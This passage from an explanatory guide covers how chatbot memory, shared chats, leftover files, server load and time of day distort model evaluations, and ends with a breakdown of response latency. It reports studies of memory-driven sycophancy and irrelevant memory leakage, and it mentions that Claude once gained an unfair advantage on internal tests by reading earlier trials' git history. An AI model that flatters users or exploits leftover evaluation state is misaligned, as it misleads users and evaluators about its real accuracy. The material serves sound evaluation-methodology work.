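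### Recommendations and opinions

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT two political personas without naming a party. Each persona consisted of four statements, on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. Using three new accounts and GPT-4o, they supplied the statements through memory in one version, through custom instructions in another, and used neither in a neutral version. They then asked every version the same eight questions in new chats.

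Answers differed clearly when the question called for a judgement. When the researchers asked for three ways to improve the world, the Republican persona with custom instructions got advice about traditional values, less regulation and secure borders, while the Democratic one got universal education, action on climate change and human rights. The news stories and scientific developments chosen followed no political pattern, and all versions described the effects of climate change in much the same way.

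The comparison between memory and custom instructions is less convincing. For six of the eight questions, the researchers collected only one answer per version, so chance differences are mixed in with the effects of the personas. They also measured the overlap in vocabulary between two answers with Jaccard similarity, the number of different words the answers share divided by the number of different words in both:

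$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

On average, answers from the two versions of the Republican persona had a similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.24 for the Republican and Democratic personas with memory. By this measure, the same persona delivered in two ways was no more consistent than two opposing personas. The measure is probably too crude, since two answers can make the same argument in different words.

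Getting the personas into memory was also difficult. ChatGPT still had stored nothing after the researchers repeated the statements ten times. It saved the Democratic persona's view on abortion after eight messages of discussion, but saved the Republican persona's opposition to diversity programmes only after 20 messages and a direct request to remember it. The notes in the two accounts therefore differed in more than their politics.

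Memory can also make one user's recommendations repetitive. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, took 1,000 preferences from real conversations and wrote open questions on the same kind of choice in a different situation. For example, someone who writes small cloud programs in Python might later ask for a programming language for an unrelated task. Six models, including GPT-6 Sol, answered each question ten times. Another model then grouped answers that were equivalent for the user's purposes. If $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$, the variety is the entropy

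$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

which is zero when all ten answers are equivalent. Across five memory systems, entropy was on average 34.1% lower than without memory. All ten answers were equivalent for about 34% of the questions with memory, compared with 6% without it.

This seems to contradict the field evaluation, where personal accounts gave more varied answers than the API. But the field evaluation compared different people, and Tan and colleagues compared repeated answers to one person. If $Y$ is the answer and $U$ the user, the total variety is

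$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid U) + I(Y;U)$$

where $H(Y \mid U)$ is the average variety within one user's answers, and $I(Y;U)$ is how much the answer depends on who is asking. Suppose that without memory, four users each get Tesla half the time and Patagonia half the time. The total is 1 bit, all of it within users. With memory, each of them always gets a different company. The total rises to 2 bits, while the variety within each user falls to zero.

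Memory can mislead anyone who repeats a question to check a chatbot's reliability, like the researcher on OpenAI's forum who wanted repeated ratings of the same papers. With memory on, the runs may agree because the same stored preference influences all of them. Their agreement would then be weak evidence of what another user would get.

### Agreement with the user and misplaced memories

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored memories cause two kinds of failure in 18 models. The first is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The second is cross-domain leakage, where a memory from one part of the user's life influences an answer about another part where it isn't relevant, such as school experiences affecting a medical answer. Each failure was tested with 200 questions, and each question came with 4 to 16 memories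 in the system prompt. Another model graded the answers.

The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and about 97% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best on both, with 4% and 59%. But each model answered every question three times, and one bad answer counted as a failure. On a single attempt, the medians work out at 28% for leakage and 87% for sycophancy, which better reflect what a user would see after asking one of these questions once.

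Two control experiments show that the memories caused most of the failures. When Pulipaka and colleagues replaced the memories for 50 sycophancy questions with memories from other, randomly chosen questions, the models' failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. Without any memories, five models still failed about 30% of the time on average. Some of these failures may be grading errors, because the grader had access to the stored beliefs even when the model did not, and may have counted coincidental agreement with them as failure.

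*Does doubling a user profile change the effect of an instruction* reports an independent rerun that found a sycophancy failure rate of 57% for GPT-5.2, close to the original 59%. The rerun used the same questions and grading model, so it confirms that the measurement is repeatable but does not show whether the questions are typical.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 people. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable after receiving artificial conversations unrelated to the user, so extra text alone can increase agreement.

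How the product processes old conversations also affects results. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports more sycophancy when models used memory systems than when they read the earlier chats directly, with much of the increase coming from the step that extracts memories from conversations. MemBubble found a similar pattern for variety. Entropy barely changed on average when models received the full history, but it fell when that history was turned into memories, possibly because a short note such as "prefers Python" stands out more than the same remark in a long conversation. If so, a tester who imitates memory by pasting old chats into API requests may underestimate its effect.

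Hu and colleagues studied why models use memories that are irrelevant to the question. In one of their examples, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two standards for sending web pages. The answer should not mention cooking. However, the memory systems they tested usually returned some memories even when none were relevant, so it was up to the model to ignore them.

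The models were bad at ignoring irrelevant memories. After adjusting for length, they gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question. Attention is the part of a language model's calculation that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. It is only a rough guide to what caused an answer, but the scores also suggest that the memories influenced the answers. On completely unrelated questions, GPT-4o mini's score for avoiding needless personal references fell from almost 100 without memory to 78 with simple retrieval and 38 with the worst memory system. Across OP-Bench's 1,700 questions and all six models, memory lowered the scores by 26.2% to 61.1%.

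Filtering out dissimilar memories doesn't fully solve the problem, because some misleading memories closely resemble the question. Strict filters also remove useful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the similarity threshold for passing memories to the model, average leakage fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use a needed memory rose from 20% to 97%.

Tone can carry over in the same way. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to write formal messages for users whose stored preferences included jokes, emojis and nicknames. The models applied unsuitable preferences in 38% to 86% of cases. One wrote to a lawyer in the style of a school newsletter. A tester who grades only the facts would miss this, while people asked which answer they prefer would judge tone along with everything else.

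### From benchmark failures to ordinary use

Most of these studies insert memories by design, and several also choose questions that are likely to cause trouble.

| Study | Stored context | What answered |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ho and Koyejo, field evaluation | Participants' own accounts | ChatGPT and Gemini |
| Jain and colleagues | Real conversations from 38 people | Models given that context |
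| MemBubble | Real conversations, combined into artificial histories | Models with separate memory systems |
| Karadal and Keküllüoğlu | Political statements from the researchers | ChatGPT |
| *The Personalization Trap* | Invented profiles | Models given the profile |
| OP-Bench | Memories from an existing set of long conversations | Models with separate memory systems |
| PersistBench | Invented memories | Models given the memories |
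| BenchPreS | Constructed profiles with preferences that don't always fit | Models given the profile |

PersistBench selected most heavily for difficult cases. A program generated pairs of memories and questions, tried them on three models, and kept developing the pairs that made the models fail. The most effective pairs then had to cause failures in three other models. For leakage, this process reduced 875 candidates to 200 final questions. The 53% failure rate therefore applies to hard cases and doesn't measure how often memory spoils ordinary answers. Pulipaka and colleagues consider the sycophancy questions close to realistic use, but the same kind of search produced them.

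The benchmarks measure how often a model fails in such cases, but not how often the cases arise in ordinary use. A tester would need both figures to estimate how often memory spoils a user's answers. If a fraction $q$ of the user's questions involve a troublesome memory, and the model fails on a fraction $f$ of those, memory spoils a fraction $qf$ of all answers. With the single-attempt leakage rate of 28% as $f$ and an invented $q$ of 2%, memory would spoil 0.56% of answers, or about one in 180.

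Failure rates also depend on the instructions that accompany the memories. Adding an instruction to use only suitable preferences cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate in BenchPreS from 86% to 13%. In the PersistBench rerun, a warning not to treat remembered beliefs as facts cut GPT-5.2's sycophancy failure rate from 58% to 41.5%. Users can't see most of the instructions in a chat product, so they can't tell whether the higher or lower rates are closer to what they would get.

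History length can matter too. In MemBubble, adding more unrelated conversations to the history generally reduced the loss of variety. Any single preference might therefore have less effect in an account with years of varied chats than in a new account that holds little else.

### Should a test leave memory on?

One objection to testing with memory off is that it measures a product few people use. Claude's individual plans and Gemini have memory on by default, and many users probably never change the setting. Wang, Ho and Koyejo argue that stateless tests don't reliably predict how models behave in practice. Their example is an educational chatbot that seems safe for children in such a test but may not stay safe as it builds up a history with a child.

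Testing with memory off also hides how well a model uses stored facts, an ability that users may want. PersistBench includes 100 questions that a model can answer well only by using a stored fact. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2% of them and GPT-4o on 53%. That difference could matter more than a few points on MMLU to someone choosing an assistant that should remember a nut allergy.

Measuring what memory adds requires a memory-free baseline. Without its control experiment, PersistBench would have attributed every sycophantic answer to memory, including those the models gave without it. The "memory on" condition also varies between accounts. Each of the 800 accounts in the field evaluation had different contents, so a test on one account shows only what that tester gets, and nobody else can repeat it exactly.

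The reply is right that comparisons between models need the baseline, but a baseline alone doesn't justify claims about what users experience. A tester can address both by asking the same questions with memory off and with several fixed profiles, then reporting the results for each condition separately.

The profiles should be short, written in advance and identical for every model. A useful set might include:

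- an irrelevant profile, which shows whether extra text alone changes the answers
- a style preference, such as short answers without working
- a belief that conflicts with some of the correct answers
- a fact that some of the questions require.

The invented comparison of models X and Y shows why the conditions need separate results. There, X scored 77% in an account with a note asking for short answers, and might have scored 89% without it. Suppose the testers now run both models in three conditions:

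| Condition | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 89% | 87% |
| Irrelevant profile | 88% | 87% |
| Prefers short answers | 77% | 86% |

X scores slightly higher than Y with memory off, but Y scores much higher for a user who wants short answers. The note asking for short answers lowers X's score by 12 points and Y's by one. The irrelevant profile makes little difference, which suggests that the drop comes from the request for short answers rather than the presence of a profile.

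A single average over the three conditions would give 84.7% for X and 86.7% for Y. Y is ahead only because the condition with the note counts for a third of the average. If one user in twenty had such a preference and the average were weighted to match, X would be ahead. The tester usually doesn't know the right weights, and separate results let readers apply their own.

The tester should also compare the answers question by question. Suppose that on a 200-question test, a profile turns 10 correct answers into wrong ones and 8 wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, although 9% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Some answers would also change if the same test were repeated, so the tester needs to run the memory-off condition more than once to see how many.

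Through the API, the tester can put each profile in the system message and leave it out for the baseline. In ChatGPT, the tester can give each profile its own account and use temporary chats, set to Personalized for the profile and Unpersonalized for the baseline. Custom instructions preserve the profile's exact wording. Saved memories are closer to what many users have, but ChatGPT may reword them, so the tester should compare what each account has stored before starting.

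The design takes more work, because 200 questions, each asked three times with a baseline and four profiles, require 3,000 answers from every model. That is practical with a script but hardly by hand. A tester who wants results from the app could run the full set through the API, then repeat a random sample of perhaps 20 questions in the app, with memory off and with the one or two profiles that made the most difference.

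## Keeping trials independent of one another and of the time of day

Switching memory off keeps old chats out of new ones, but trials can still affect one another. Questions in the same chat share a context, and an agent (a model that works through a task on its own, using tools and files) may find files left over from an earlier trial. Conditions on the company's servers can also make many trials go wrong at once, even if those trials share no context or files.

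### Questions in the same chat

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) measured how much earlier conversation in the same chat affects accuracy. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, asked both on their own and after other conversation, with total lengths of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

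The models' accuracy fell by a relative 3.5% to 13% after long, unrelated chats from a public collection. Most of the drop came early, with GPT-4o falling from 52.4% to 45.3% after only 4,000 tokens of context and changing little with longer histories. A tester would reach 4,000 tokens after about ten 300-word answers.

When the history consisted of other exam questions, Gemini Flash had the largest relative drop, 73%. It scored 47.6% without a history and 12.8% after a long series of questions on subjects such as law and philosophy. Its score fell mainly because the formatting instructions appeared only at the start of the chat, and the models often drifted into formats that the grading program couldn't read. When the researchers repeated the instructions just before the final question, Gemini Flash scored 43.8%. Anyone who has to put several questions into one chat should therefore repeat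 the instructions with each question.

The unrelated chats didn't change the order of the six models, but the exam questions did. Without the repeated instructions, Claude Haiku rose from last place to third and Gemini Flash fell from third to last. All six models are now old, and the smallest drops in the study are no larger than the variation between runs.

Hankache and colleagues used ready-made answers in their histories, whereas in a real test the model reads its own answers, including the wrong ones. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested how a model's own earlier replies affect its results. Şenol took 48 maths problems that other researchers had split into pieces and sent the models one piece per message, either keeping the model's earlier replies in the context or leaving them out. GPT-4o mini solved 43 problems without its earlier replies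 and 33 with them. Mistral-7B, a small open model, solved 17 without them and 3 with them, often because it kept replying that it needed more information after it had received the last piece. Llama 4 Scout solved 46 without them and 41 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In these problems every message built on the earlier ones, so the loss may be smaller for unrelated questions.

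A loss of accuracy during a long conversation may be hard to notice from the answers alone. In Şenol's second experiment, which used 100-turn conversations, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, but the answers remained much more coherent than that drop would suggest.

Earlier turns can also push a model towards a particular wrong answer. In *The Right Source Is Not Enough* (2026), two speech models answered 3,000 spoken questions after either neutral or competing turns. The competing turns lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 78.7% in one model and from 48.2% to 39.7% in the other. A written test could accidentally have the same effect if two questions have similar wording but different answers.

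The researcher on OpenAI's forum wanted repeated ratings of the same papers, but in a shared chat, earlier scores may influence later ones. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports this effect in models that rated several qualities of a text in one context. A high score for one quality was followed by a higher score for the next than the text justified. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the model saw a randomly chosen earlier score before giving its own. The random score contained no information about the text, so any shift towards it was an error. The paper concludes that earlier scores compromise later judgements, although the model also saw an attempt number, which may have contributed to the effect.

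Some tests need the conversation history because the final question depends on it. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, took 180 real conversations and had GPT-5.4 mini answer the last message both with and without the earlier turns. In an estimated 44.7% of cases, the two answers differed enough to change what the user might do. The model answered only once each way, so some of these differences could have appeared between two identical runs. The answer with the full conversation was better in 36% of cases and worse in 6%, which makes sense for last messages such as "Which one would you choose?" For conversations like these, testers should keep the history, start each conversation in a new chat and count the whole conversation as one trial.

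### Files left over from earlier trials

An agent can pick up information from earlier trials even if its context starts empty. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by looking at the git history from previous trials. Git stores successive versions of a project's files, so its history can contain an earlier attempt at the same task.

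Leftovers from earlier trials can also lower scores. If old files fill the disk after the 60th trial, the next 40 may all fail for the same reason, and the later tasks will look harder than they are. Anthropic warns that such trials aren't independent.

A trial may leave data outside the agent's own folder. Suppose the task is to book a flight, and the grading program checks whether the airline's database contains the reservation. If the first trial books the flight and nobody resets the database, the second trial can pass even if the agent does nothing.

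To keep trials independent, the tester should build a new environment for each one from the same saved copy and delete it afterwards. The copy should include only the git history that the task needs. The tester also has to reset caches, databases, the agent's own notes and any accounts it uses on outside services. Two quick checks can catch mistakes. The tester can leave a harmless marker file after one trial and check that it is gone at the start of the next, and can run the grading program before the agent starts to confirm that it reports a failure.

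State left over from earlier trials also distorts estimates of reliability. If an agent succeeds in 75% of independent trials, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is $0.75^3$, or about 42%. But if the second and third trials can copy a successful first one, the chance of three successes can rise to 75%, and the agent looks much more reliable than it is.

### How many independent questions a test contains

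Ten answers from one chat usually give less information than ten answers from separate chats. If an early misunderstanding makes the model get the next five questions wrong, the tester has found one problem but counts five wrong answers.

The size of this effect depends on the correlation $r$ between answers in the same chat. With $r = 0$, one answer gives no information about another. With $r = 1$, the answers in a chat are all right or all wrong. If each answer's score has variance $\sigma^2$, the total score for a chat of $m$ questions has variance

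$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)r]$$

The correlation therefore multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)r$. Dividing the number of questions $n$ by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent questions that would measure the average equally precisely:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, take 100 questions in ten chats of ten, with $r = 0.2$. The factor is $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$, so the test is worth about 36 independent questions. If the model gets 70% right, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) is

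$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{35.7}} \approx 0.077$$

or 7.7 percentage points. A tester who treats all 100 answers as independent would calculate 4.6 points. The 95% confidence interval, which is about two standard errors either side of the score, is 55% to 85% instead of 61% to 79%.

The table gives the effective sample size of 100 questions for several invented correlations, along with the standard error at 70% accuracy.

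| Correlation $r$ | Ten chats of ten | Standard error | Fifty chats of two | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4.6 points | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 0.05 | 69 | 5.5 points | 95 | 4.7 points |
| 0.2 | 36 | 7.7 points | 83 | 5.0 points |
| 0.5 | 18 | 10.7 points | 67 | 5.6 points |

Adding questions to a single long chat soon stops helping, because the effective sample size of one chat can't exceed $1/r$. With $r = 0.2$, it stays below five however many questions the tester asks.

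For factual questions, $r = 0.2$ is probably too pessimistic. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) used simulated conversations to measure how strongly a behaviour in one answer predicted the same behaviour in the next. For wrong answers to factual questions, the results correspond to a correlation between neighbouring answers of 0.02 to 0.14 in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The correlation was higher for other behaviours, reaching 0.40 for sycophancy in Opus 4.5 and averaging almost 0.6 for refusals in three smaller open models.

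Some of this correlation may come from the questions themselves, because Simhi and colleagues put similar ones next to each other, and a model that lacks the knowledge for one may also lack it for the next. In a further test with Llama 3.1, they kept the question the same and compared cases with different preceding answers. Their figures for factual questions correspond to a correlation of only about 0.03. Carry-over was also weaker when they shuffled the topics, which is a reason to randomise the question order if a test has to use long chats.

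The formula above assumes that any two answers in a chat are equally correlated. If the influence fades with distance, the loss is smaller. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, uses another formula for this case, where $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring answers:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, 100 answers carry about as much information as 67 independent ones instead of 36, and with $\rho = 0.6$ as much as 25. Researchers often ignore this problem. Schessl looked at about 30 papers that analysed individual turns of conversations, and 26 made no correction for it. In Schessl's own data, 34 of 81 significant results were no longer significant after correction.

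A tester with many chats can estimate the correlation from the data instead of guessing it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how much the scores within a group vary together. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. For a chatbot test, each chat would be a group, though the method needs more than a handful of groups to work well. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for these calculations.

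A correct standard error doesn't remove bias from a score. If the earlier turns lower accuracy by five points, the margin of error will be centred on a score that is five points too low. Starting a new chat for each question avoids both this bias and the dependence between answers.

### The time of day

Trials in separate chats may still take place at the same time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested whether a model's accuracy depends on when people use it. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, they sent the same physics question to one fixed version of GPT-4o through the API, ten times every three hours. The model had to decide which of four statements about batteries and light bulbs were true, and earned a quarter of a point for each correct decision. Its 6,930 answers scored an average of 0.63 out of 1.

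Tschisgale and Wulff averaged each batch of ten scores and looked for repeating patterns with Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular waves. Six waves were statistically significant, with periods between 8.6 hours and 7.3 days. Together, they accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averaged scores. The combined wave rose by 0.139 from its lowest point to its highest, so two testers who asked at the worst and best moments could expect scores about 14 points apart on a scale of 100.

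None of the six waves had a period of 24 hours. The researchers attribute this to a daily pattern that differs between weekdays and weekends, which would produce waves of about 21 and 28 hours instead. They found waves of 21.0 and 30.9 hours. They suspect that server load is the cause, because a company might use faster but less accurate methods when demand is high. However, they didn't measure load, and they tested only one question and one model.

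The published figures also fit a simpler explanation, which is chance. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260. Even if the hour had no effect, averages of ten such scores would have a variance of

$$\frac{0.260^2}{10} \approx 0.0068$$

The study's results imply a total variance of about 0.0069, and random variation between answers could account for nearly all of it. The significance test has a similar weakness. Each of about 88 frequencies had a 5% chance of passing by luck, so around four should pass that way, and six passed. A small daily or weekly effect remains possible, but the study is weak evidence for a swing of 14 points.

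Personal impressions of good and bad hours are unreliable for the same reason. If someone asked GPT-4o this question ten times in the morning and ten times in the evening, the two averages would differ by 0.12 or more about a third of the time by chance alone.

Anthropic denies lowering the quality of its models because of demand, the time of day or server load, in a statement quoted by InfoQ (2025). The statement doesn't cover OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anthropic made it after three technical faults worsened Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Some requests went to the wrong servers, and some answers contained odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's internal checks didn't catch the faults right away. A test run entirely within those weeks would have measured the faults together with the model, whatever the time of day.

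### Time limits and overloaded machines

A slow server can lower a model's score without making any of its answers worse, because many test programs stop waiting after a fixed time and count the task as failed. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested a model with a deadline while varying the number of requests the server handled at once. About 79% of the answers with reasoning were valid and on time with 8 simultaneous requests, but only 1.4% were with 56. Nearly all the failures were late answers. Answers without reasoning always met the deadline, although their average time rose from 2.6 to 14 seconds. A deadline on a busy server can therefore make a reasoning model look much worse than a quick one, even if its answers are better.

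If a fraction $q$ of trials run out of time and the model answers a fraction $a$ of the others correctly, its score is $(1-q)a$. Two models that both get 85% of their completed answers right would score 83% and 75% if the first ran out of time in 2% of trials and the second in 12%. Leaving out the late answers can also distort the scores, because models often take longest on the hardest questions. It's better to set a generous limit, repeat the trials that exceed it and report how many there were.

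The tester's own machines can also affect agents' scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computing tasks, with six different limits on resources such as memory. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, and the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors was 0.5% rather than 5.8%.

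Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level prevented many crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the affected tasks would have failed anyway. Removing the limits then raised the score by almost 4 points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. The agent could now use methods that needed a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. Because the limits affect which solutions are possible, two agents with different limits would effectively take different tests.

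Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads under 3 points on such tests unless the setups are documented and match. It also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the API's response times vary with traffic, but it hasn't measured this effect.

### Other users' requests

Server load can also change the wording of an answer through rounding. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how many requests arrive. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6.

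LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that servers split up these sums differently depending on the batch size. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens comes next. The model then continues from a different text, and the answers may diverge completely.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison, attributes the inconsistent outputs of almost all language model services mainly to varying batch sizes. Setting the temperature to zero, which turns off the random choice of tokens, therefore doesn't guarantee identical answers. People who run models on their own machines can use a deterministic mode in SGLang, software described by LMSYS, but users of commercial services usually have no such option.

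Rounding can change a model's answers at busy times, but there is no particular reason to expect it to make them worse. Repeated trials average out this variation along with the model's ordinary randomness. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because doing so can change the average score. In one of Miller's theoretical examples, setting the temperature to zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

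### A schedule for accuracy tests

The following schedule compares models X and Y on 200 questions, with three attempts per question and model, or 1,200 trials in all.

1. List every question three times and assign the three attempts to different days of one full week, at varied hours.
2. Shuffle the questions within each day.
3. Send each question to both models, one straight after the other, and choose at random which model goes first.
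4. Start a fresh session for every trial. This can be a stateless request, a new chat with memory and personalisation off, or a newly built environment for an agent.
5. Use the same generous time limit for both models, and repeat failed requests according to a rule chosen in advance.
6. Record the date, time, model name and any error for each trial.

This comes to about 86 questions a day, or 11 every three hours. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend measuring at even intervals for at least one full week, at least once a day and ideally every hour. The evidence for a weekly pattern is weak, but a script can spread out the trials with almost no extra effort. Sending all the questions at once would put the whole test into a single hour, and the requests could slow each other down.

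Alternating between the models matters more than finding the best hour. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, X answered on a busy evening and Y on a quiet morning, so the conditions contributed to the difference in their scores. When both models answer the same question within minutes of each other, conditions that affect both equally largely cancel out. A fault at only one company doesn't cancel out, but the tester may notice that its model performed unusually badly that day. Asking the questions in random order prevents a usage limit or a software update late in the day from always affecting the same ones.

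In the analysis, three attempts at one question don't count as three independent questions. The tester first averages them for each model, then subtracts Y's average from X's to get one difference $d$ for each of the 200 questions. The standard error of the average difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{200}}$$

Miller recommends this paired comparison. It is usually more precise than comparing two overall scores, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. If each model's score has a standard error of 3 points and the two models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 3.0 points. Treating the scores as unrelated would give 4.2 points.

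More attempts per question bring diminishing returns, so after a few attempts it is more useful to add new questions. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, then by Miller's formula three attempts per question cut the variance of its score by 44% compared with one. Further attempts can cut it by at most two-thirds in total, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

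A tester working by hand could use 20 questions and randomly split them into two halves. The tester asks both products the first half on a weekday evening and the second half on a weekend morning, then swaps the halves the following week. With a new chat for every trial, this takes 80 chats. At 70% accuracy, the standard error of each product's score could be as much as 10 percentage points, so a test of this size can detect only large differences.

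## What a response time is made of

Response time, from sending the prompt to receiving the complete answer, is the sum of several delays, and the model causes only some of them. Alternating between two models and spreading the trials over a week keeps the time of day from biasing the comparison, but it doesn't explain why one answer takes 15 seconds and the next takes 30.

### From the key press to the last word

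When the user presses Enter, the app sends the message over the internet to the company's servers. This usually takes a small fraction of a second, depending on the user's connection and distance from the data centre.

The servers check the account and its usage limits, and may refuse the request if they are overloaded. A request that gets through waits in a queue until a machine has room for it. This wait is close to zero when demand is low, but at busy times it can be the longest part of the delay before the first word, as Gaikwad (2026) explains in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*. If the server takes requests strictly in order, a short question can be held up by someone else's long document.

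The model then processes the whole context, a stage called prefill. It handles many tokens at once and stores intermediate results for each, so it doesn't have to repeat this work for every word of the answer. Prefill time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the context. Custom instructions and stored memories add to that length, so prefill takes slightly longer on a heavily personalised account.

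The next stage is decode, in which the model generates its reasoning tokens and then the answer, one token at a time. For every token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory, which usually limits the speed more than the arithmetic does. Because servers process requests in batches, the pace can change mid-answer as other users' requests start and finish. A server that runs short of memory may interrupt a request and redo part of the work later, which the user sees as a pause.

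If the model uses a tool such as web search, it writes a query, waits for the results, reads them and continues generating. One answer can include several such rounds, and the time each takes depends partly on websites that the AI company doesn't control.

Safety checks can add time before and after the model runs. *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (2026) shows a typical service in which a filter inspects the output before it reaches the user. A filter that works on blocks of text has to hold words back until it has a full block. This may be why OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure service sometimes deliver text slowly and in large chunks. According to AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, some users fixed the problem by switching the output filter from its default mode to an asynchronous one.

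Finally, the text travels back to the app, which displays it. Some apps even out the flow of text, so words don't always appear on screen at the pace the model generated them.

### An approximate formula

For a single request, the main delays add up to

$$T \approx T_{\text{network}} + T_{\text{queue}} + T_{\text{prefill}} + N \times t + T_{\text{tools}}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens generated, including reasoning tokens, and $t$ is the average time per token. Testers outside the company can't usually time safety checks or display separately, so these count as part of the network delay here.

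| Part | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Network | The tester's connection and location |
| Queue | Server load, and the plan or speed tier |
| Prefill | Length of the prompt and stored context, model, hardware, caching |
| Number of tokens | Model, question, effort setting, requests for short or long answers |
| Time per token | Model, hardware, server load |
| Tools | Question, product settings, outside websites |

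A reasoning model's response time often depends mostly on the number of tokens it generates. At 0.02 seconds per token, 5,000 reasoning tokens take 100 seconds, so saving half a second on the network makes little difference.

The time per token depends on the hardware as well as the model. It can also depend on the question when the system uses speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. The guesses are right more often for code than for creative writing, so code comes out faster.

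Even the temperature setting, which controls randomness, can affect how fast a server generates text. Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, ran 1,000 requests on the same hardware at two temperatures. The server generated 5,573 tokens per second at temperature 0.7 and 6,767, or 21% more, at temperature zero.

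The formula assumes that the steps run one after another. If several agents work at the same time, as they may in GPT-6 Pro, multiplying all their tokens by the time per token overstates the wait.

### Time to first token and time per output token

Tests of speed often report two figures in addition to the response time. Gaikwad defines time to first token (TTFT) as the time from the start of the request to the arrival of the first output token. It covers the network, the queue and prefill. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average time for each token after the first:

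$$\text{TPOT} = \frac{T - \text{TTFT}}{N - 1}$$

A TPOT of 0.05 seconds means 20 tokens per second, or about 900 English words per minute, which is several times faster than most people read.

Gaikwad, an independent researcher, submitted these definitions to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The definitions are not standards. The IETF's website lists the companion document, *Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving* (2026), as an individual draft, and the current version of the terminology draft expires in February 2027. The drafts are still useful because companies and researchers use words such as "latency" differently.

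Reasoning models make both figures ambiguous. Suppose a model generates its first token after 0.6 seconds and then one every 0.02 seconds, and the first 600 tokens are hidden reasoning. The time to first token is 0.6 seconds if hidden tokens count, but the user doesn't see any of the answer until 12.6 seconds. A report has to specify whether it counts hidden tokens.

A tester can get the generation speed wrong in the same way. The 200 visible tokens arrive within about 4 seconds. If the tester divides the total of 800 tokens from the company's usage report by those 4 seconds, the model seems to generate 200 tokens per second, but its real speed is 50.

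Chandrasekar and Kramberger of Google propose dividing the whole response time by the number of tokens, so that long and short answers can be compared. Gaikwad advises against reporting this figure alone, because it hides how long users wait for the first word. A model can also improve its figure by padding its answers, because any fixed delay is then spread over more tokens. With a fixed delay of 4.6 seconds and 0.02 seconds per token, a 100-token answer takes 6.6 seconds, or 0.066 seconds per token. A 1,000-token answer takes 24.6 seconds, almost four times as long, but scores better at 0.025 seconds per token.

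### How the hour can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, model A needs 800 tokens to answer a question and model B needs 1,000. In a quiet hour, both generate a token every 0.02 seconds, and the network and prefill take 0.6 seconds. In a busy hour, the time per token rises to 0.035 seconds and each request first waits 4 seconds in a queue.

| | Network and prefill | Queue | Generation | Response time |
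|---|---|---|---|---|
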